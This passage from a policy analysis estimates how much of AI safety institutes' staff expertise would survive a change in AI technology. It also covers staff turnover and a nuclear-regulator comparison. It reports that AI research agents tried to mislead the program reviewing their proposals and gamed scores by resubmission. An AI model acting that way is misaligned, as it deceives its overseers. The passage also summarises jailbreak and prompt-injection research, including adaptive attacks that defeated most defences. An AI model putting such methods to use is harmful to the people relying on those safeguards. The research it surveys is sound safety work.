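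The comparison has a serious weakness because the new systems still worked with language. A researcher who had spent ten years on translation could read what ChatGPT wrote and spot its mistakes, but could not do the same with a protein sequence. The change these researchers lived through is therefore closest to the mildest case for the institutes, a model with different internals, although it was far more disruptive than a change from one chatbot design to another would probably be.

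Both sets of interviews also covered mainly people who had done well. Gururaja and colleagues required at least three publications in relevant venues and acknowledge that they may have missed people who left. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that nobody he knew had quit, but there had been some "quiet quitting".

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, comes closer to counting everybody. He identified 5,403 researchers who had published at least three papers on language technology between 2015 and 2020, and for whom these made up at least half of their output. Between 2021 and 2026, 4,181 of them (about 77 per cent) published at least one more, and the other 23 per cent stopped publishing on the subject. The 23 per cent doesn't measure how many failed to adapt, because some will have retired or taken company jobs that don't involve publishing,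 as happens in any six years. Jurgens has no earlier period for comparison.

The researchers who stayed changed where they published. On average, the share of their papers in the main programmes of the field's own conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points, mostly because a new second tier at those conferences took 14.8 points. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 points, and Jurgens calculated that 58 per cent of this rise came from researchers sending work on the same topics to different conferences. He found no significant difference between junior and senior researchers in how far they moved, which counts against the idea that young specialists are the least able to adapt.

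Jurgens also measured how similar each researcher's topics were before and after, using a cosine similarity like the one in the pivot formula. With broad categories, the similarity was about 0.95 both for people who had moved to other conferences and for people who hadn't. But 74 per cent of the papers fell into a single category, artificial intelligence, so almost anyone would have looked consistent. When he sorted the papers into 50 narrower groups, the topics of those who had moved had changed noticeably more. Any measure of how much expertise survives therefore depends on how finely the expertise is divided, and an institute that described all its work as "AI evaluation" would find no loss whatever happened.

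### When old expertise misleads

Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes someone worse at a new task than they would have been without it. For example, a driver who moves from Britain to France may look the wrong way at a junction. Language researchers provide a better documented example from AI.

Researchers at Google published the transformer design in the summer of 2017. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, presented it to academics at a workshop in New York and stressed that his team had designed it without using any insights about language. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that the main reaction was that it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy of Yale had joined a research team that summer whose members discussed whether to look into transformers and agreed they were a passing fashion. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas, who had worked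 on language for decades, thought the design was the wrong model of how to process language. He still thinks so, but says he hadn't realised what such a model could do after training on a lot of data.

The specialists' expertise misled them. They knew that language has structure and that systems ignoring that structure had usually done badly. Nazneen Rajani, who was then one of Mooney's students and had less experience to unlearn, remembers that she and others in their reading group thought the paper looked like a turning point.

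This evidence has limits. The researchers were recalling these events about eight years later, when everybody knew that transformers had succeeded, and people who had rightly dismissed other new designs had no reason to tell a reporter about it. Scepticism also set most researchers back by little more than a year. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that beat earlier systems on many language tests, and most of the field began using transformers.

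An institute can learn more from how researchers discovered their mistakes than from the mistakes themselves. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, expected GPT-3 to fail at logic questions and planned to show his colleagues that its abilities were a party trick. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to them that he had been wrong. His expertise had led him to expect the wrong result, but it also let him choose questions that would be a fair test. Sam Bowman, who then taught at New York University and now works at Anthropic, saw the change coming earlier because he had the routine job of checking scores submitted to a public benchmark. He noticed that more and more of the best results came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale.

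Like Bowman, institute staff test one system after another and can compare the results. An official who never sees test results, and hears about AI mainly from familiar companies, lacks this protection against an outdated rule of thumb. But Bowman could see the trend only because people with new methods submitted results to his benchmark. If a dangerous robot or protein model never entered an institute's tests, the staff could repeat those tests for years without learning that anything had changed.

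### From image classifiers to chatbots

Specialists who attack AI systems have already had to change technology once. In the 2010s, most of them worked on image classifiers. They showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Several leading members of that group, including Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, now attack language models.

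In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, compare the two kinds of work. The paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the 2026 version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue from case studies and didn't survey researchers or measure anyone's skills, but they describe exactly what the move made harder.

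For an image classifier f, a picture x and its correct label y, an attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and no pixel changes by more than 8/255

Pixels usually take values from 0 to 255, so the limit is about 3 per cent of the range. A computer can easily check both conditions. Researchers who attack the same classifier can compare their success rates. They can also find strong attacks automatically, by calculating from the classifier which way to adjust each pixel.

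For a chatbot M, the attacker looks for a prompt p such that

J(M(p)) = harmful

where J is whoever or whatever judges the answer. Nothing limits p, which can be a single word or a hundred pages, and the judge is often another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges have counted any answer except a refusal as a success. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 of 100 dangerous requests, answers another 40 with harmless generalities, and gives real help with 20. A careless judge would report a success rate of 60 per cent, and a careful one 20 per cent. A defence can also look almost perfect if it uses a filter similar to the judge, because the filter and the judge miss the same answers.

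The researchers no longer had a precise definition of success, which their best method of searching for attacks had relied on. Text can't change by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can, so the old mathematics for improving an attack works badly on it. Rando and colleagues say that the strongest attacks used to come from computers and now often come from people. That has become less true since they first wrote. In the anthrax test, for example, AISI's experts used their own algorithm to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

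The principle of testing a defence against attacks designed for it carried over from the image era. Researchers then kept announcing defences that had stopped every known attack, and others kept breaking them by designing a new attack for each one. In 2017, Carlini and his supervisor David Wagner broke ten methods of detecting altered images this way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and others, set out principles for the field based on this lesson. One reason it gives for testing a defence is that real adversaries will attack the system and adapt to its defences.

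In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and others applied the same principle to twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the inventors of most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The principle still applied without revision after eight years, even though the systems, the attacks and the definition of success had all changed.

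Rando and colleagues give another example of experience that transferred. Some researchers now try to detect jailbreaks by looking for patterns in a language model's internal numbers. Researchers who worked on image models are suspicious of this approach because they saw similar detectors work at first and then fail against newer attacks. They could be wrong this time, in which case their suspicion would be an example of negative transfer. So far the evidence supports them, since other researchers have already found such methods unreliable.

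Not everyone agrees that the move made the work worse. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that the image tasks were toy problems and that researchers are now facing the real difficulties of security for the first time. Others say the new task is simpler in one respect, since a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier should label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. AISI has also found that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues reply that this progress is against average attacks, and that most models still fail against worst-case ones.

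These disagreements are about how well the field is doing, and neither side suggests that the image veterans' way of testing was a handicap. The veterans' experience therefore supports a high estimate of how much the attacker's way of thinking, the most general layer of jailbreaking skill, carries over to language models, and a low estimate for particular techniques. But this evidence comes from researchers like Carlini and Tramèr, who are among the most successful people in the field, and image specialists who couldn't make the move have left no comparable record.

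Moving away from chatbots could also reverse some of these losses. A robot arm either enters a forbidden area or it doesn't, so testers would again have a clear definition of success. Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as a picture, which an attacker could alter slightly, pixel by pixel, as in 2017. An institute with a few veterans of image attacks would have an advantage over a team of chatbot specialists with such models, but not with protein models, where only laboratory tests can finally settle whether a design is harmful.

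### A regulator that knew one kind of reactor

Every commercial nuclear power station operating in the United States uses light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, built its rules and its staff's expertise around that design. In the 2010s, companies began planning reactors that use liquid sodium, helium gas or molten salt instead of water.

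Some of what NRC staff knew became useless or misleading for these designs. Much of light-water safety analysis concerns what happens if the water escapes and the solid fuel overheats and melts. The chance of a meltdown had been a central measure of safety, but it means very little for some molten salt reactors because their fuel is already liquid. Staff and industry had to use another measure, based on how likely an accident is and how much radiation it would release. Similarly, a tester would learn little by looking for jailbreaks in a protein model that has no refusals.

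The NRC set out its plans for reviewing non-light water reactors in a strategy dated December 2016. The first item in its *Non-Light Water Reactor Implementation Action Plan* is to acquire enough knowledge, technical skill and capacity to review them. The agency had to estimate its coverage, in the sense used for AI testers, by working out what skills the reviews would require and comparing them with what its staff had. It then had to close the gap by training staff, hiring, or paying outside specialists.

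NRC staff received training early. In 2017 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had run an experimental molten salt reactor in the 1960s, prepared a twelve-part course on the technology for them. The knowledge was still available after about half a century out of use because a public laboratory had kept it. NRC reported in 2020 that its staff had also been trained that year in the Licensing Modernization Project, the new method for judging safety without assuming a particular design.

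The rest took longer, partly because of a shortage of skilled people. NRC based its plans for 2019 partly on which staff members had the necessary skills. According to NRC, the staff issued a framework for judging unfamiliar kinds of fuel in March 2022, more than five years after the strategy, and guidance on what companies should put in their applications in March 2024, more than seven years after it.

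Staff also learned by doing reviews. According to NRC, in 2021 they assessed six technical reports from Kairos Power, which wanted to build a small test reactor called Hermes, cooled by molten salt. Kairos applied for a construction permit that year, and NRC granted it in December 2023. Hermes was the first non-water-cooled reactor the agency had approved for construction in over fifty years. Oklo applied in 2020 to build a small reactor of another unusual type, but NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because the company hadn't supplied enough information. We can't tell from that rejection whether the staff were ready, since even a perfectly prepared regulator would turn down an incomplete application.

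Hiring seems to have been the weakest part. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which campaigns for new reactors, listed four main barriers to licensing them efficiently, and the first was the difficulty of hiring, training and keeping qualified staff and managers. The group wants faster approvals, so it has a reason to emphasise the agency's faults. Congress's auditors don't have that reason, but GAO's *NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing* (2023), published six and a half years after the strategy, concluded that the agency's changes had improved the process without fully dealing with the problems of reviewing advanced reactors.

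NRC's own later assessment is more confident. In a report required by the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, NRC says it is prepared to review advanced fuels, including those for reactors not cooled by light water. An agency's statement that it is ready is weaker evidence than an audit, but NRC's recent work gives it some support. In December 2025, staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled plant that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about a year and a half, against an original plan of 27 months. Political pressure may explain part of the speed, because President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The speed is also little evidence of the review's quality, which might not become clear until the plant has run for years.

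The change took NRC between five and nine years, depending on what counts as finished, and NRC has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900m a year. The AI institutes are much smaller. They would have less to do, since they don't issue licences, but they might have far less time, because AI developers can release a new kind of system without asking anyone, whereas a company has to talk to NRC for years before it starts building a reactor.

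### Bought knowledge and kept competence

A regulator that moves into a new field can pay for knowledge that a scientist would have to learn or get from a collaborator. At a public meeting on unfamiliar reactors in January 2022, according to NRC's *Periodic Stakeholder Meetings*, the agency presented work with Sandia National Laboratories on estimating radiation doses near a reactor, and work on nuclear data with support from Oak Ridge. NRC's staff didn't need to become the country's best specialists in either subject, so the pivot penalty applies to them less strongly than to a scientist working alone.

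NRC couldn't buy the ability to reach a decision that would hold up. Its staff have to know what the law requires of an applicant, which questions they may ask, how to record their reasons, and how to defend a decision at a public hearing or in court. A laboratory can calculate how far a radioactive cloud would spread, but NRC has to decide whether the result is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision. This competence took decades to build, and most of it applied to a molten salt reactor as well as to a water-cooled one, although the staff had to rewrite some of the technical rules. That carryover supports the high retention estimates for law, negotiation and government.

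Organizations that buy expertise also need some of their own. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the companies it licenses to act as "intelligent customers", meaning they must understand the work they buy well enough to specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The same applies to a regulator that uses contractors. If a laboratory's model assumed the wrong kind of fuel, somebody at the NRC would have to notice. Twelve lessons on molten salt wouldn't make an inspector an expert, but they might be enough for the inspector to notice when an expert had skipped a step.

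Of the AI institutes, the EU's AI Office is most like the NRC, because it enforces the law. AISI is more like the attack researchers, because it mainly offers its own experiments and would lose some standing with developers if it had to buy them from others. The American centre falls between the two, because its taskforce lets it borrow specialists.

Independent outside experts are also harder to find in AI. The NRC could turn to national laboratories that had worked on unusual reactors since the 1950s and didn't sell them. For specialised scientific models, the institutes can similarly turn to universities and biosecurity organisations such as SecureBio. But the people who best understand a powerful robot or a system that never stops learning might nearly all work for the company that made it, so an institute that paid them for advice would be asking them to assess their own employer's product.

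## Estimating how much expertise would survive

If the people who best understand a new kind of AI are employed by the company that made it, an institute will depend heavily on what its own staff know. The retention formula gives a rough estimate of how much of that knowledge would stay useful, but the estimate is a judgement because the formula's inputs are judgements.

### Retention in the four cases

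Evaluation has a weight of 35 per cent here, general machine learning 20 per cent, and the other three skills 15 per cent each. These weights are based on AISI's job adverts, with two increases. Prompting has a higher weight because staff learn most of it at work, and policy judgement has a higher weight because the adverts are mainly for technical posts.

| Skill | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
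|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and jailbreaking | 15% | 65–90% | 20–40% | 10–25% | 20–80% |
| Evaluations | 35% | 80–95% | 40–60% | 35–55% | 40–80% |
| General machine learning | 20% | 75–90% | 70–90% | 65–85% | 50–75% |
| Threat modelling | 15% | 90–100% | 40–80% | 50–70% | 65–90% |
| Policy judgement | 15% | 85–95% | 70–90% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| **All expertise** | | **79–94%** | **48–71%** | **43–62%** | **45–81%** |
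| **Middle of the range** | | **87%** | **59%** | **52%** | **63%** |

For a system with no text interface, the middle values give

R = 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.80

which is 0.045 + 0.175 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.12, or 0.59. The lowest values add up to 0.475 and the highest to 0.705, and the other columns work the same way.

The total depends most on the estimate for evaluation. For a system with no text interface, moving that estimate from the bottom to the top of its range changes the total by 7 percentage points, compared with 6 for threat modelling, 4 for machine learning and 3 each for the other two. Evaluation also has the largest effect in the other three cases, mainly because of its weight. Jailbreaking matters much less than its fame suggests. If jailbreaking expertise became worthless, the middle estimate for a system with no text interface would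 fall only from 59 to about 55 per cent.

Changing the weights has a fairly small effect on the estimate. If they were based only on the main requirements in AISI's eight adverts, evaluation and machine learning would get a third each, threat modelling 17 per cent, prompting 11 per cent and policy judgement 6 per cent, and the middle estimate would be 61 per cent. The share varies more between individuals. A red teamer with 40 per cent of her expertise in jailbreaking, 30 in evaluation, 20 in machine learning and the rest split between threat modelling and policy judgement would keep about half. An official whose expertise was 60 per cent policy judgement would probably keep about 70 per cent.

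The low end of each range assumes that every skill holds up badly, and the high end assumes that every skill holds up well. The errors in the five estimates probably aren't independent, because the same kind of reasoning produced all of them. If one estimate is too high, the others probably are too. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range for a system with no text interface would shrink to about 54 to 64 per cent.

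The middle value for the continual learner, 63 per cent, is the least useful number in the table, because the range covers two kinds of system and it is a poor guess for either.

### Coverage of a scientific model

The table below estimates coverage for an institute like AISI if it had to focus mainly on protein-design programs. The figures are all judgements, and the second column accounts for both what staff know and how many of them know it.

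| Part of the new work | Weight | Share staff can already do | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and laboratory judgement | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Building tests and scoring results | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Training, running and altering models | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Knowing who could misuse a design, and how | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Law, negotiation and advice | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| **Whole job** | | | **39%** |

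Coverage is lower than the 52 per cent retention because biology counts for much more in coverage. Chemistry and biology make up only about 4 per cent of what staff now know, on the weights used for retention, so they add little to retention even though all of that knowledge would stay useful. Biology is 40 per cent of the new job. If staff could do 5 per cent of the biology instead of the assumed 15, coverage would be 35 per cent, and if they could do 30 per cent, it would be 45.

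The table also indicates where new people would help most. Perfecting the staff's machine-learning skills would add 3 points to coverage, while hiring five biologists would add 10 points if the full job needed 20.

Coverage would probably be even lower for a robot, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) at least has a team that works on biology. At least seven of the eight openings on its job board in autumn 2026 had titles that mentioned neither robotics nor reinforcement learning.

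### Staff who leave

Government will keep the expertise that is still useful after the technology changes only if the staff who have it are still there. Many will have left by then, and their departures could remove more expertise than a new paradigm makes useless.

No AI institute's turnover rate seems to be public, so the nearest figures are for the British civil service as a whole. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) puts turnover at 12.7 per cent in 2023/24 and 8.9 per cent in 2024/25, including moves between departments. Markson's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) reports an official figure of 6.9 per cent for 2025–26, a five-year low, but this appears to leave out such moves. The broader measure fits better because an institute also loses testers who move to other departments. At the high end, Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil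 service falls* cites an estimate that about a third of senior civil servants left or changed roles in 2022–23.

If a share d of the staff leaves each year, the share of today's staff who remain after n years is (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share leaving each year | Basis | Share of today's staff left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | UK civil service, 2025–26 | 70% |
| 8.9% | UK civil service with moves between departments, 2024/25 | 63% |
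| 12.7% | The same, 2023/24 | 51% |
| 20% | Assumption for an AI institute | 33% |
| About 33% | Senior UK civil servants, 2022–23 | 13% |

The assumption of 20 per cent comes mostly from the contracts. The European Commission is offering new contract staff at the AI Office one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. If everyone served the full six years and start dates were evenly spread, a sixth of these staff, or 17 per cent, would still leave every year. CAISI told applicants for its Frontier Assessment team that it could extend the appointment "up to four years without further competition". If that means four years in all, the same calculation gives 25 per cent. Some people will leave early, while others will find a permanent post and stay. CAISI staff may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless somebody certifies in writing that keeping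 them serves the public interest.

Recent events suggest that 20 per cent isn't an exaggeration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as director of the US centre in July 2026, three months after taking over, and MeriTalk describes this as the centre's second change of leadership in three months. The centre's parent body, NIST, has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). In Britain, Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a Financial Times report that several AISI employees had taken sick leave for stress, and that the pace of testing unreleased models had lowered morale. These reports don't give a departure rate, and people under stress don't always resign.

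The institutes were also built quickly in response to public alarm. Britain's health department grew the same way when it took on many people during the pandemic. The Institute for Government reports that the department's turnover was over 50 per cent in 2022/23 and 25 per cent the year after, as those people looked for work elsewhere, before it fell back to 10.5 per cent.

If 20 per cent of staff left each year, about 33 per cent of today's expertise would remain after five years. After a move to systems with no text interface at that point, about 59 per cent of the remainder would still be useful, or about 19 per cent of the original. Five years of departures would remove the same share of expertise as the change of technology if about 10 per cent of staff left each year, which is close to the civil service's figure for 2024/25.

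This comparison overstates the harm from departures, because institutes replace the people who leave. If the replacements were just as skilled, the institute would lose nothing, whereas a new paradigm would make the replacements' knowledge less valuable too. The harm from turnover is that more of the staff are inexperienced. If a steady 20 per cent left each year, 36 per cent of the staff at any time would have been there for less than two years, compared with 17 per cent at the civil service's 2024/25 rate.

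Turnover can help, because a director with 100 technical posts and 20 vacancies a year can change the mix of skills quickly without dismissing anyone. The people who leave may also be the most specialised, since AI companies compete hardest for experts on language models. If so, more of the remaining staff's expertise would survive than the average for all staff.

### What stays when people go

An institute keeps its software, such as the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Inspect and HiBayES, and whatever its staff have written about how they work. It also keeps its agreements with companies, including the new research agreement with Google DeepMind that AISI announces on its home page. An agreement with DeepMind would help little, though, if the dangerous system came from a robotics firm.

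The ability to recruit is probably the most valuable thing an institute keeps, because it works for any technology. Institutes differ a great deal in this ability. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, hiring at the office in autumn 2025 took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, compared with seven-figure packages at the leading AI companies. The office was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed the previous December.

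Some departures only move expertise from one government body to another. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025, and the AI Office had earlier recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Most salary offers on its red team fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and nearly half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil service pay.

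The US government's difficulty is finding enough qualified people. CAISI recruited its Frontier Assessment staff under a special power that lets NIST skip the usual ranking of candidates where there is a "severe shortage". A new paradigm would worsen the shortage for a while, since every company and government would want the same few experts. An institute that normally takes several months to fill a post would be among the last to hire them.

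### AI agents doing the engineering

Institutes may need fewer people for some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that did research on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write the code and train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected any method that made it clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

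For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. No human idea had scored above zero under the rules on three of the seven, and the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea on the other four.

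Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 8.6 hours would cost about $170, not counting the chips that trained the models, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Two of the three authors also work with or for Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents.

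Still, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results in 30 trial runs, which suggests that the ability to propose training methods is becoming less scarce. The ability to write experiment code, search the literature and run many variations is also becoming less scarce, and these skills all belong to general machine learning and the software side of evaluation. If agents raised the share of test-building that staff could handle from 40 to 60 per cent, and the share of model training from 80 to 95 per cent, coverage of the protein work in the coverage table would rise from 39 to about 46 per cent.

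The agents had help that staff facing a new kind of AI would lack. People had chosen and checked the benchmarks beforehand, and Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve against without one. A new paradigm would start with few benchmarks or none, so staff would first have to decide what to measure. The agents also got feedback within an hour, but if each attempt required making a protein in a laboratory, 48 hours wouldn't be enough for a single attempt.

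The agents also relied on published research. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98 per cent used the same basic technique, which came from the dominant work on the subject. They would have much less research to rely on if the system were new.

People also have to check the agents. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Staff who have read many transcripts would recognise this behaviour, so automation makes their experience more valuable as long as the agents are language models, whatever system the agents are working on.

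Automation may slightly lower the share of expertise that survives. Agents are taking over machine-learning work, and machine learning is among the most durable of the five skills. If agents did half of this work and staff stopped maintaining their skills in that half, machine learning would carry less weight and the middle estimate for a system with no text interface would drop from 59 to 57 per cent. Staff would have less general knowledge to fall back on, but they would need less of it for as long as the agents worked.

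### The cost of preparing

An institute can prepare by hiring different people, giving present staff different work, keeping people longer or writing down what they know. In AISI's red-team job advert, an offer in the middle of the pay scale is about £110,000. The employer's pension contribution adds about £18,000, so a year of a tester's time costs at least £128,000 before overheads. The table uses this rough figure to cost the options for an institute with 100 technical staff and a £66m budget. The sums are illustrative, and AISI hasn't proposed any of them.

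| Measure | Approximate cost a year | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists in robotics or reinforcement learning | £640,000 | Coverage |
| Ten testers spending three months each on other kinds of model | £320,000 | Coverage, and a little retention |
| Two weeks a year for everyone to write down methods | £500,000 | What remains after departures |
| Ten per cent more pay for technical staff | £1.1m | The number who stay |

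Hiring is the quickest way to add a missing skill, but a director has to guess which skill will be needed. A robotics engineer would help a great deal if the new danger were a robot, but not much if it were a protein model. A specialist in reinforcement learning is the safer choice, because both robots and the kind of agents Sutton and Javed want to build learn by trial and error. Developers also use the method to train language models, so the specialist would have plenty of work in the meantime. But hired specialists leave too. If 20 per cent left each year, fewer than two of the five would remain after five years, and anyone who stayed might have spent the time testing chatbots.

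Rotation costs half as much, but it teaches people only a little about another kind of system. If ten testers a year each spent three months on protein models, robots or game-playing agents, about 30 of them would still be on the staff after four years, even with 20 per cent leaving annually. They would know which of their habits had failed on those systems, which an institute can't easily learn any other way. They might also be better at judging whether an outside expert's work was sound. The American nuclear regulator's early course on molten salt reactors served a similar purpose.

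The table doesn't include the lost testing that those ten people would have done. In a year when developers release several dangerous models, a director would find it hard to defend taking anyone off testing them. AISI's existing five days a year for learning would be easier to protect, but would give each person only about a month of practice over four years.

Writing methods down helps to preserve expertise when people leave. If written records preserved 30 per cent of what leavers knew, the share of today's expertise still available after five years would rise from 33 to 53 per cent. That 30 per cent is a guess, and judgement about when a score is too low is harder to record than a procedure. Records do not improve retention in the strict sense, because a language-model jailbreak is useless on a protein model however well it is documented. Staff would probably gain most by recording why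 they designed a test as they did, because the reasons apply to more systems than the test does.

There is a little evidence that shared records help. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt in a fresh session and relied on notes of what they had already tried, much as new staff might rely on their predecessors' records. Removing the forum where agents read one another's results lowered the share of the flattery problem they solved from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, and removing the written survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each comparison was a single run, and people, unlike the agents, don't always read everything they are given. The European Commission seems to see the need, since its call for operations staff asks for experience in knowledge management and in training newcomers.

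In theory, keeping people longer has the largest effect. Halving departures from 20 to 10 per cent a year would raise the share of today's staff remaining after five years from 33 to 59 per cent, but nobody knows whether a 10 per cent pay rise would achieve that when companies offer many times as much. The Institute for Government suggests two measures that parts of the British government already use. Digital specialists can earn more each year without changing jobs, and the Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some roles, which may help explain its low turnover. An institute could do both, although a minimum term might put off candidates with other options.

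Longer contracts would also change what people choose to learn. Someone with one year guaranteed, and a good chance of working for an AI company afterwards, has much more reason to study that company's models than to spend three months on robots that may not matter until 2031. A four- or five-year contract would make the rotation more attractive to them and more worthwhile for the institute.

All four measures together would cost AISI about £2.6m a year, or 4 per cent of its budget. The US centre could afford much less. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year with overheads, so five specialists would take about a sixth of the centre's $11m budget. It could more easily afford to rotate three or four people a year and borrow specialists through its taskforce, but it would need someone on its own staff who knew enough to tell whether the borrowed specialists were right.
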